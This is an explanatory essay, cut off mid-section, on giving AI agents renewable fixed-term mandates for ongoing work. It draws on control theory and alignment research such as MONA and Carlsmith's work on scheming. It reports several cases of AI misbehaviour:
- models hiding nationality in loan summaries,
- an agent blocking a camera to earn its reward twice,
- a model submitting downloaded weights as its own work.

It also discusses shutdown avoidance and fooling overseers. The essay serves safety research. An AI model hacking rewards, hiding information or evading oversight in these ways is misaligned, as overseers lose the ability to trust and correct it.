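# Renewable, time-limited mandates for AI agents doing indefinite work

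## Indefinite work and the proposal to run it in renewable periods

A renewable mandate is a way to give an AI agent a job that has no natural end. A human authorizes the agent to work for a fixed period on a fixed budget, and the agent's authority expires at the end of that period unless a human authorizes another. The simpler alternative is to leave the agent running until somebody stops it. Interest in renewable mandates comes from a long-standing worry in AI safety that a system with long-term goals would have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If people can divide indefinite work into fixed periods, the agents doing it may not need long-term goals.

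### Agents, episodes and mandates

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, that runs in a loop with access to tools. In each cycle, according to the glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, executes the tool calls and keeps the loop running without human input between steps. An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it acts independently, so one that often pauses for approval has little autonomy.

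*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, sets its minimum for inclusion somewhere in the middle of that scale. A system must do most of its tasks independently, though it may rely on the person it works for at critical decisions. It must also be able to break a high-level objective such as "make money" into subgoals and plan over the long term.

Most jobs people give to agents, such as booking a flight or fixing a bug, can be finished. Indefinite work has no state that counts as complete, so the stopping point has to come from outside the work. Keeping a company's servers running is indefinite because hardware fails, software needs updates and traffic changes for as long as the company uses the servers. Managing a warehouse is also indefinite, as is a research programme in which each answer raises further questions. Whether work is indefinite doesn't depend on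 how long it takes. Building a factory may take four years but still ends, while server maintenance might take a few minutes a day and never be complete.

An open-ended mandate is an assignment that continues until someone stops it. A renewable mandate ends on a set date unless a human authorizes another episode, where an episode is one bounded stretch of an agent's work in deployment, with a stated objective, a budget and an end date. (The word also has a life in the training of AI systems, where the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two concepts of an episode. A stretch of deployed work is neither of them.)

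A human can stop an agent under either an open-ended or a renewable mandate, but only the renewable one ends if nobody does anything. Suppose the manager who set up a server agent leaves the company and her successor doesn't know it exists. Under an open-ended mandate, the agent keeps administering the machines with last year's permissions and objective. Under a renewable one, it loses its access on a date she set in advance. That could be awkward, since the servers may then have no administrator.

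### Long work and long-term goals

An agent capable of indefinite work need not have an indefinite goal. An actuary can project a pension fund's liabilities sixty years ahead in a job that lasts a week, because a client wants the table by Friday. Nick Bostrom stated the general point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A server agent may need to know that a security certificate expires in fourteen months, and may need a decent forecast of traffic two years out, without having a goal about how things stand in two years.

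The distinction matters because the classic argument about power-seeking depends on the agent's goal. Bostrom observed that a few subgoals would help with a very wide range of final goals: staying in operation, keeping the goal intact, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. This is called instrumental convergence. Nobody has to build in a desire for survival or money, because an agent that is switched off can't advance its goal, and one with more resources usually can advance it further.

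The duration of an agent's goal matters because most of these subgoals are investments. Suppose an agent could spend ten hours acquiring spare computing capacity that would then save it one hour a month. If its goal ends in thirty days, it loses nine hours overall. If its goal has no end, it comes out ahead from the eleventh month onward. Similarly, an agent with an endless goal loses every future month of work if it is shut down, while an agent with a thirty-day goal loses at most the days that remain. The agent with the thirty-day goal therefore has a much smaller stake in avoiding shutdown, though it still has some until the thirty days are over.

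The worry is about what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report lists the ability to execute long-term plans among the capabilities that would make this possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the ability to earn or seize money and computing resources autonomously. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The argument from instrumental convergence can't settle the disagreement, because it describes what would be useful to an agent that pursued a long-term goal, not whether any given system pursues one.

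### Drexler's bounded services

The proposal to address this worry with bounded work goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) suggested thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, and objected to picturing it as one powerful agent with aims of its own. These services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His usual example was machine translation. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, and Drexler argued that making such a system vastly more intelligent wouldn't give it one.

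From there he argued that power-seeking would be a waste of effort for a system performing a bounded task. When an objective is limited in time, space and scope, remote and long-term effects add no value to it, so the system has no incentive to bring them about. If the objective also penalizes resource use and side effects, then optimizing the system harder makes it *less* inclined to stray from the task, because off-task planning is penalized and gains nothing. This is contrary to a common intuition, and it seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on someone putting those penalties into the objective. A company that pays for computing time has a strong reason to penalize its use, but less reason to penalize harm to outsiders.

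A time limit alone would not be enough, as an old example in the report shows. Around 1990, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked to Drexler that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could have the subgoal of converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a narrow subject and a game ends, but the goal sets no limit on the resources the player may consume.

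Drexler held that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, naturally bounded in scope and duration, including those that make up an ongoing service. Developing the system, providing the service, consulting users, supplying resources, monitoring quality and upgrading the system are separate tasks, and each can finish. On this view, a company can keep a service running indefinitely without a permanent agent.

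He cautioned that it was an open question how many tasks resemble translation in this respect. He also warned that a learning system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from a short position. Even when the services are bounded, he added, the organizations that use them will go on pursuing resources and survival.

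The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted that many services could be bounded but doubted it of the service that coordinates the others. Such an overseer would have to carry out and monitor complex plans, and would therefore probably need arbitrarily long episodes. Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by decomposing the overseer into bounded services too, in which case their disagreement would come down to how well the decomposed version competes. He also expected efficiency to squeeze humans out of the loop, until some combined system received a goal like maximizing shareholder value. (Drexler, he reported, agreed that this would be dangerous.)

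Server maintenance looks more like the work of Ngo's overseer than that of Drexler's translator. Each restart or update is a bounded task, but something has to decide which comes next and keep track of a migration that takes four months. A renewable mandate gives the agent doing this coordination an end date even if the work has no natural stopping point. Ngo's objection still applies in a different form, because the end date may interrupt unfinished work, and what matters then is how much damage the interruption does.

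In a 2023 essay on what he called open agencies, Drexler described an arrangement in which some models propose plans, others criticize them, and separate agents carry out the selected actions under schedules, budgets and accountability mechanisms. Monitoring then informs the next revision of the plan. He stressed that these are roles, and that very capable models could fill all of them. The limits apply to what a system may do in its role and don't require making it less intelligent.

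Any chain of episodes needs continuity. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argued that knowledge, skills and models of the world can persist from one task to the next without a persisting entity that has a drive to preserve itself. He reasoned that developers select AI systems for performing tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for surviving. He allowed that self-preserving behaviour could still arise in other ways, such as from imitating the human writing in the training data or from economic pressure. He claimed that the structure as a whole reduces risk without eliminating it.

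His January 2026 essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, considerably narrows the disagreement with his critics. It grants that analyses of instrumental convergence are often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, and disputes only that high capability requires such systems. It also maintains that getting an AI to accept correction isn't a problem when plans provide for their own revision. That conclusion seems premature, because a provision for revision helps only if the agent carrying out the plan follows it or something outside the agent forces it to.

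### The cycle, with a server agent as the example

The bounded task, the budget and the human who chooses among plans come from Drexler's writings. Those writings are mostly about how large projects break into tasks, and less about how a standing job continues from month to month. The ideas for that part of the design come from other sources, including OpenAI's shutdown timer and a proposal for "authority leases". The design therefore combines ideas from several sources rather than following one author's complete scheme. It runs as a cycle of five steps.

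Take a company that has an agent maintain its servers on 30-day mandates. The details are invented.

1. Define the episode. The head of operations writes down the objective for 1 to 30 March: keep the online shop reachable 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of outage over the thirty days, and install security updates within a week of their release. "Keep the servers healthy" would not do, because on 30 March nobody could say whether the agent had done it. She also writes the scope, the record of what the agent may do, with which tools, at what cost and until when.

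2. Grant budget and authority. The budget is a hard ceiling on what the episode may consume, say $4,000 in cloud charges and a fixed amount of computing time for the agent itself. The authority takes the form of a lease, a permission that lapses by itself at a set time unless someone extends it. The agent's credentials let it restart machines, install updates and rent extra capacity within the ceiling, and they stop working at midnight on 30 March. They don't let it delete backups or issue new credentials. The company's access system enforces all this, so the limits don't rest on the agent's good behaviour.

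3. Work. Inside those limits the agent acts without asking. When a disk fails at three in the morning on 12 March, it moves the data to another machine and nobody has to get up. Autonomy within the episode can be high, which is where the design differs from approving each action separately.

4. Hand over. Before the end date the agent prepares the handover: the records, memory and unfinished work that it leaves for the next episode. In March this includes a database migration that is half complete, a certificate that expires the following spring, and a fault that has occurred twice without explanation.

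5. Decide on renewal. The head of operations reads the handover, compares it with the company's own logs, and either authorizes an episode for the next thirty days or changes the terms first. She may also do nothing, in which case the credentials lapse and an engineer takes over the essential maintenance. The servers keep running in that case too. Only the agent's authority over them ends.

The renewal interval is the time between one re-authorization and the next. An interval of thirty days, which is an arbitrary choice, means about twelve decisions a year. The same model can return on 31 March with the notes it made on the 30th, under terms that the head of operations has had a chance to change. If she approves every renewal without reading the handover, the company is doing extra paperwork for something very close to an open-ended mandate.

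## Dividing indefinite work into bounded episodes

Model predictive control is a standard engineering method, widely used in industry, for running a process indefinitely while making only short plans. It uses rolling-horizon planning, in which the controller plans a fixed period ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, then plans again from the new state. An agent on a renewable mandate is in a similar position, and the mathematics of model predictive control gives some idea of when a series of short plans adds up to a good long one.

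### Planning a fixed distance ahead

*Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011) describes model predictive control (MPC) in three steps. The controller measures the current state of the system and computes the best sequence of actions over the next n time steps. It carries out only the first action. Then it measures the new state and repeats the process. Engineers accept this limited horizon because computing the best plan for an unlimited future is usually intractable.

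In the version with a terminal value, the controller minimizes

J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + F(xₙ)

Here x is the state of the system at each step, u is the action taken at that step, and ℓ is the step's cost. F is the terminal value, a rating of the state in which a short plan leaves the system. Because the formula adds up costs, a bad final state gets a high F.

Without F, a chain of short plans can go wrong in a specific way. Each plan can push a cost just past its own end, and the next plan can do the same. Pannek and Worthmann give a test for this. Let V(x) be the cost of the cheapest n-step plan from state x, with no terminal value, and suppose the controller takes one step and arrives at x′. The test is whether, at every step,

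V(x) ≥ V(x′) + α · ℓ(x, u)

for some fixed α above 0 and no greater than 1. That is, the bill for the next n steps has to shrink by at least a fraction α of what the controller has just paid. If it always does, then running on short plans forever costs at most 1/α times as much as the best infinite plan. With α at 0.8, that is 25% more at worst. Under some further technical conditions the system is also stable, which means roughly that it settles at the desired state and stays there.

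A long enough horizon passes the test, but the computing effort grows rapidly with n. In a small worked example, Pannek and Worthmann tried 128 starting points. Three-step plans failed the test from some of them, and four-step plans passed from all of them. (The three-step plans still brought the system quickly to its target in a typical run. The test is sufficient for stability, not necessary.)

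All this assumes a desired state in which costs fall to zero. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (2022) notes that a controller that minimizes running costs directly can in general perform far from optimally. But if the best way to operate the system is a steady state, the loss disappears as the horizon grows, because of what engineers call the turnpike property. *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints* (Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer, 2019) shows for one class of problems that the optimal plan stays near the best steady state for several steps in a row, much as drivers with different destinations use the same motorway. Short and long plans therefore begin in much the same way.

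A terminal value can make up for a short horizon if it approximates the costs still to come. However, *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) avoids terminal conditions because a constraint on the final state generally reduces the range of starting points from which the controller works, and a terminal cost makes it much harder to estimate how far the result falls short of the optimum.

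The analogy with a renewable mandate is imperfect because an engineer's controller always looks n steps ahead, so its horizon moves forward with it. A server agent that plans only to the end of its mandate looks thirty days ahead on 1 March but only a few hours ahead on 30 March, when preparing for April gains it nothing. How far an agent looks ahead and how long its authority lasts are separate settings, so the company could let the agent plan past its own end date. On 30 March it would then plan to the end of April, even though its credentials lapse that night. Alternatively, the company could keep the short plans and add a terminal value.

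### A repair that never pays within the month

Suppose a fault on one server wastes 3 hours of work a month. Repairing it takes 10 hours, and the saving begins in the month of the repair. Over one month, the repair saves a net 3 − 10 = −7 hours, so an agent that plans one month ahead with no terminal value doesn't make it. The calculation is the same every month, so after a year the fault has wasted 36 hours and is still unrepaired.

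Pannek and Worthmann's test detects this failure. The total for the coming month is 3 hours in both March and April, so it hasn't shrunk. Planning further ahead solves the problem here. Over three months the repair still loses an hour (9 − 10), but over four it gains two (12 − 10), so an agent that always planned four months ahead would make the repair immediately, even if its authority lasted only one month.

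A one-month plan gives the same result if it includes a terminal value, which is credit for the state the plan leaves behind. A repaired server saves 3 hours in each of the next eleven months, so the repair adds 33 hours of terminal value. The total is −7 + 33 = +26 hours, so the agent makes the repair.

The figure of 33 doesn't need to be accurate, because any value above 7 leads to the same decision. Somebody who believed the repair would save only one hour a month, and set the value at 11, would still choose correctly. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly proves that, in training, rewards for individual steps preserve the best final outcome only if, taken cumulatively, they rank the agent's possible actions correctly. A score based only on the latest record can get the ranking wrong because it leaves out earlier evidence. For example, the server agent's unexplained fault might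 look harmless to anyone who reads only the log from the month it last occurred.

The agent is the obvious candidate to set the terminal value because it knows the machines and may be the only party that knows about the fault. But if the company judges the agent partly by the value of what it leaves behind, the agent can improve its evaluation by inflating its estimate of that value.

Crediting an agent with savings that come after its mandate ends can cause problems even when the estimates are honest. In the earlier example, acquiring spare computing capacity would lose the agent nine hours within thirty days. Under the rule that justified the repair, the extra capacity is also credited with the next eleven months of savings, at one hour a month. The total becomes −9 + 11 = +2, so the agent pursues the extra capacity. A general instruction to leave everything in the best position for future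 work is very close to a long-term goal, whatever the mandate's end date.

This is a strong reason for the overseers to set the terminal value, and what they include in it matters more than the exact numbers. The head of operations can penalize failing disks, overdue updates and undocumented changes, and give no credit for computing capacity or credentials that the agent accumulates. If the company needs more capacity, a person can order it. The agent can still supply evidence, such as logs showing the three wasted hours, before she sets the values for the next episode. Some worthwhile investments won't be made because nobody thought to include them in the terminal value, but that seems acceptable for routine maintenance.

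She could also avoid estimates by waiting to see how April goes and crediting the March episode with the actual savings. This would be more accurate, but if the results fed back into the agent's training, it would also teach the agent to care in March about how things look in April.

### Training on approval instead of results

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind study that problem in training. They are concerned with reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high reward by behaving in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff and no single step looks bad enough for a human to catch.

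Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, adjusts each action to increase the sum of present and future rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA adjusts each action to increase only

r₀ + A₀

where A₀ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for what comes later. The agent still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. There is also a version that counts the rewards of the next M steps and then adds the approval, which has the same form as the engineers' cost formula with a terminal value set by the overseer.

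Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the present approval, so it may gain by misleading the person who gives it.

They compared the two kinds of training in three environments:

- In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made passing them easy, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA it earned less reward in training and wrote better code.
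- The second involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training the model learned to smuggle nationality into the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality.
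- The third was a toy grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimized over long horizons learned to block it. The MONA agent didn't.

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality openly, but it kept hiding nationality anyway. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, and that the penalty therefore hadn't taught it to hide nationality.

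In the grid, the researchers varied the quality of the overseer's foresight by adding random error to the approvals. With more error, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to do the task properly, but even with a lot of error there was some horizon at which it performed well without hacking. This fits the repair example, where a poor estimate was good enough.

The most important result for terminal values came from a version of the loan task in which Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of a model finish the job after each summary and used its result as the approval. The hacking came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step *seems* good to the overseer beforehand, and not on what follows from it. They rank six ways of producing approval by how much it depends on outcomes.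 The safest is for the overseer to predict how she would complete the task herself. At the other end, she waits for the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect the best choice will often be for her to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the work, without seeing what it then does.

This advice goes against a strong trend in how developers train agents for long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, explains that a single reward at the end provides less information per step as tasks get longer, so rewards for intermediate steps have become a central technical problem. Those rewards are compatible with MONA only if they are not derived from the eventual outcome, which rules out several convenient ways of generating them automatically.

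MONA has considerable limits. It doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as code that recognizes the expected test inputs and returns the memorized answers. It also rules out good strategies that humans can't appreciate in advance. The researchers' example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would rather improve monitoring. The two language-model environments also have only two steps each, far fewer than a month of server maintenance would involve.

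Filan (2025) raised another doubt about the programming experiment in an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers. If the grader scored only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would earn the same reward, so nothing in MONA would favour the thorough ones. Lindner thought that the grader, itself a language model, had probably also preferred more comprehensive tests. So MONA removes the incentive for the hack, but something else has to make the honest approach at least slightly more attractive.

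Filan also raised an objection with Lindner that Richard Ngo had made in 2020. An overseer who approves a step because of where she expects it to lead can be wrong. For example, she may reward an AI's first paragraph because she imagines it leading to a bestseller, when it is really the opening of a book of propaganda. Lindner had already conceded that a superhuman system might find ways to make a bad strategy look good, but he expected the strategies a system finds by default to look odd to people. So the method's safety depends partly on how hard the system searches for ways to fool its overseer.

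*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher using the same grid with the camera, shows how much also depends on the quality of the approval. In the data released with the original work, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples. With the best classifier, the agent also never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. As Heath acknowledges, this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and most were single runs. Longer training might restore the performance or bring back the hacking.

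A renewable mandate applies to deployment and doesn't by itself change how the model was trained. The head of operations can judge the March episode by its results without creating the problem that MONA addresses, as long as her judgement only decides whether the agent continues. But if the company uses her decisions to train the next model to win renewals, it is rewarding actions for outcomes that come months later.

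### Long-term aims from short-term agents

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* argues that an agent that works only for approval of its next step can still serve long-term goals, such as a company's goal of having its servers in good order next year. In the report's toy example, a person wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. She has an AI that can find a plan and adapt it as things change, but the AI cares only about the reward she gives it for the steps it proposes now.

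The argument assumes that she can recognize a good step even though she can't produce one. The AI's best way to get its reward is then to propose steps that actually lead toward the billion. She carries them out, asks for the next ones, and by the end of the year may reach a goal she could never have reached alone. The AI has planned far ahead while optimizing only for its next reward. Carlsmith adds that such a system may be best thought of as a succession of distinct agents, each optimizing over a very short time.

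He assumes that the AI is not powerful enough to seize control of the reward process. He also considers what happens when the person's judgement is poor. If the AI can persuade her to reward plans that won't work, she gets attractive plans that fail rather than plans aimed at taking power. This is a much better outcome, though she could still lose a lot of money.

People also care about outcomes long after a job ends, which is a reason to give AI systems long-term goals. A developer wants its model to refuse help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Carlsmith suggests that humans may be able to guard against distant harms in other ways, including by reasoning about a proposal's consequences themselves. In the server case, an agent whose goals extend only to March may see no reason to keep records that an auditor will request in five years, but the company can deny it permission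 to delete them.

Carlsmith lists four reasons why someone might accept all this and remain pessimistic:

1. The tasks that matter most may be too hard for people to check, let alone carry out.
2. Developers may lack the control over a model's goals that they would need to keep them short-term. (A goal that extends past the period over which training could reward or punish the model is a beyond-episode goal.)
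3. It may be fairly easy to turn a powerful short-term agent into a dangerous long-term optimizer.
4. The method may not be competitive with training long-term optimizers directly.

He considers all four fair and says the worry in the third is correct. He still thinks a short-term system doing long-term work is quite a bit safer than a system with a long-term goal, though he thinks people may well train systems with long-term goals anyway.

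The third doubt is especially relevant to renewable mandates. A program that repeatedly prompts a short-term planner for the next step and executes it already behaves a lot like a long-term agent, and the harness around a server agent is such a program. Under a renewable mandate, that loop runs for at most thirty days before a person has to decide whether it continues. During those thirty days, nobody reviews each step before it happens, whereas someone does in Carlsmith's example. His argument therefore supports the monthly plan that the head of operations approves better than it supports the actions the agent takes without prior review.

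### Servers and research programmes

Server maintenance is well suited to short plans. It has a steady state worth returning to, in which the shop is reachable and the updates are current, and neglect usually causes visible problems within weeks. The head of operations can use the logs to estimate roughly what a fault would cost if left unfixed. She can also see that a half-finished database migration is worth finishing, even if the agent is the better engineer.

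A research programme has no steady state to aim for. An experiment may contribute nothing until the fifth experiment after it, and nobody can tell what an unexplained result is worth until someone explains it. If reviewers give credit only for findings, an agent on a monthly mandate has the same reason to avoid difficult questions as the server agent had to avoid the repair. Reviewers could work out the value of the repair by multiplying three hours by eleven, but they can't do a similar calculation for research.

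*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how late the gains can come. It tested six models on 25 tasks in speeding up or otherwise improving the software that trains and runs AI models, with 12 or 24 hours for each task. In 135 of the 150 runs, the model improved on its best score in the second half of the time. In 51 runs, a new best score came after at least a quarter of the total time had passed without progress. On one task, Qwen 3.8 Flash was stuck at a score of 6.05 for almost seven hours and then reached 8.58.

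A reviewer who ended every run once a quarter of its time had passed without progress would have lost all 51 of those improvements, though 22 of them were gains of 1% or less. Choosing between agents early would also have been risky, since GPT-6 Astra led overall after a quarter of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 led at the halfway point. But these figures overstate the case for letting runs continue in one respect, because software in the experiment prompted the agents to keep working whenever they tried to finish early, and a company would have to pay for all the hours that produced no improvement.

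The tasks were also easier to review than most research, because an agent could submit solutions during the run and get scores back, within limits on how many it submitted and how often. But the score alone wasn't enough to judge a submission. In one early submission, Claude Opus 5.5 downloaded the weights of the human-designed solution it was supposed to beat and submitted them as its own. A second model, which checked each submission against the rules, rejected it.

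Slow, irreversible experiments seem to be harder for agents. In *SlowLab* (2026), language models ran a simulated year of experiments that they could not undo. They chose settings close to those a grower would have used anyway, and did much worse than a conventional numerical optimizer with the same budget and tools. A reviewer of a slow research programme shouldn't rely too heavily on the agent's opinion about which line of work deserves another month.

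The reviewer could instead judge how well the agent did the work: whether it ran the experiment it had described, reported the failures, and left data others can use. Like MONA's approval, this judgment doesn't depend on how the finding turns out. Heath points out that rewarding statistically significant results brings back the pressure that produces false discoveries, but that checking only whether the agent followed the procedure may restrict it too much to discover anything. For a research mandate, it seems sensible to have someone who knows the field set the terminal value, and to expect that person to be wrong fairly often.

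### A research loop with no end date

Dividing research into short experiments doesn't make the mandate short. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch, which has an agent improve the code that trains a language model. The agent changes one file and trains the model for five minutes. According to the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*, it keeps the change if the result improved, reverts it if the result got worse, and then tries something else.

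Each experiment is tightly bounded. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent may modify one file, has one metric to improve and works within a fixed time limit. It also reports that Karpathy's instructions include a criterion for when the agent should stop looping and report its results. But under the instructions Verdent quotes, the agent must never stop or ask whether it should go on, because the human might be asleep and expects it to "continue working indefinitely until you are manually stopped". VentureBeat reports that Karpathy described the aim as the fastest research progress "indefinitely and without any of your own involvement".

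Autoresearch is an open-ended mandate divided into five-minute experiments. An agent could run up to 288 of them a day, and no person has to make a decision when one ends.

The loop also has the planning problem of the neglected repair, in an extreme form. It keeps a change only if the score improves within five minutes, which is a one-step plan with no terminal value. This makes the agent extremely short-sighted even when it has unlimited time. For example, it discards a rewrite that makes the model slightly worse now, even if that rewrite would make three later improvements possible.

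The program could easily be converted to a renewable mandate. The five-minute limit is already enforced in code, but "never stop" is only a line in a text file, so the owner could delete it and have the agent's access to the machine expire after a week. The person who reads the week's results could then give another week to a change that lowered the score, which the loop can't do.

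## Whether bounded episodes keep an agent's goals bounded

An agent whose goal ends with its mandate has little reason to invest in anything that pays off afterward. If a server agent cares only about what happens before its mandate ends at midnight on 30 March, it has no reason to spend two hours in the middle of the month hiding credentials for use in April. Under monthly mandates, a plan that took a year would also need twelve successive agents to make sacrifices for a result that at most the last of them cared about.

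This is the strongest argument that bounded episodes make agents safer, and it extends to deception. A system that hides its real aims until it has more power gives something up now to get more later. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay on AI systems that care only about the near future, grants that, intuitively, an agent that never made this trade would have no incentive to deceive anyone.

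The argument seems right for an agent whose *goal* ends on 30 March, but a mandate ends only the agent's authority. A consultant may take a three-month contract mainly to meet people who will be useful for the next decade, and she will still have that ambition when the contract ends.

Even a goal that did end with the month would leave some risk. Carlsmith points out that a system trained to seek reward within a month would have an incentive to join an attempt to seize control of its reward process if the attempt would pay off in that time. Software can do a lot in a month, so this condition is not very restrictive.

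### The period over which training rewards an agent

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of a training "episode". The intuitive episode is a unit that the developer finds natural and rewards at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action for which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode was at most six months, because no update to the model could have depended on later events. It could have been far shorter.

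Developers can accidentally give a model an incentive to look beyond what they call an episode. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and a developer might call the prediction of one token an episode. But in the usual design of these models, the computing done for one token can help with later ones, so training also rewards a model for preparing for later tokens.

Even when the incentivized episode is known, the model's goals may extend beyond it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes, and the model learns the goal of collecting gold coins over all time, which he calls a beyond-episode goal. The two goals may earn much the same reward in training, so training may never correct the longer-term one. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have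 selected people for caring about the world a trillion years from now, though some people do care about it.

The thirty days that the head of operations writes into the scope are a different period from either of these, and setting them doesn't change the model's training or the goals it produced. A model whose goal is to follow its instructions will take the end date into account, but if it has some other aim, it will learn from the date how much time it has. So the end date helps limit what the agent pursues only if training has already given it the goal of respecting such limits.

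An agent may also misjudge which period it is in. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses AIs that want a high reward on their current episode. It treats how long such an AI *believes* the episode lasts as a key question for takeover risk. An AI that expects its reward after one small job has little time to take over. If it regards its whole deployment as one long episode, taking control becomes a more plausible way to get a high reward. A server agent that finds eleven earlier handovers in its files, all for the same machines, could reasonably conclude that its episode has lasted a year and is still going.

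### Short-sighted learners that learned to invest

Carlsmith illustrates the gap between the two kinds of episode with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each day an agent can either take a reward of +1 or give +10 to the next day's agent. If the developer calls each day an episode but training teaches the agent to choose the +10, the incentivized episode must be longer than a day.

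Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already run an experiment of this kind, with smaller rewards, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Defecting adds 1/2 to an agent's reward on the current step and subtracts 1 on the next, so an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step and one that always defects gets −1/2. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward. They wanted it to defect, because they were looking for learners that would ignore how their actions affect their own future situation. Their practical concern was recommendation systems, which can improve their predictions either by modeling users better or by making users more predictable.

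Ordinary policy-gradient learning, which makes an action more likely when a reward follows it, behaved as intended. The agents almost always learned to defect.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned only from its current reward. One possible explanation is that the copying rewards performance over a longer period than the learning does, but this doesn't explain why cooperation also appeared when the copying happened after every step. For that case, the researchers suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is receiving the benefits of that earlier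 cooperation when the algorithm compares scores.

The researchers also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, with no copying between agents. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. An agent that usually cooperates will usually be in the good situation that its last cooperation produced, and the algorithm credits the benefit to its current action. This happened only when the researchers started each agent in the good situation and gave it one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that setup, the agents always learned to defect.

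These systems were extremely simple, so 10 in 30 shouldn't be taken as a rate for modern AI. But the experiments do show that a developer can tell an algorithm to ignore the future and still get an agent that invests in it. Another result hints that stronger systems are more prone to this. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made users' interests shift faster and further in a simulated news service, but only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate.

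Carlsmith concludes that people need to examine the details of each training process and run experiments. He isn't fully convinced that even policy-gradient learning is safe in this respect. Suppose, in his +1 and +10 example, that the agent thinks there is an even chance that yesterday's agent was generous. It then expects 5 from cooperating. If yesterday's agent was generous, it gets 10 when it cooperates, and an algorithm that reinforces behavior when the reward is higher than expected might strengthen cooperation, at least early in training. Carlsmith says he is still confused about this case.

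### Evidence from language models

For language models, the closest evidence is about whether they pursue reward at all, not how far ahead they look. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader, meaning whatever scores its answers, changes its behaviour. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, was a collaboration between the research group Apollo Research and OpenAI.

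The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward one style of Python code while some other authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used the first style in programming tasks. If the first copy used it much more often, that means the model follows the grader's preference when the two disagree.

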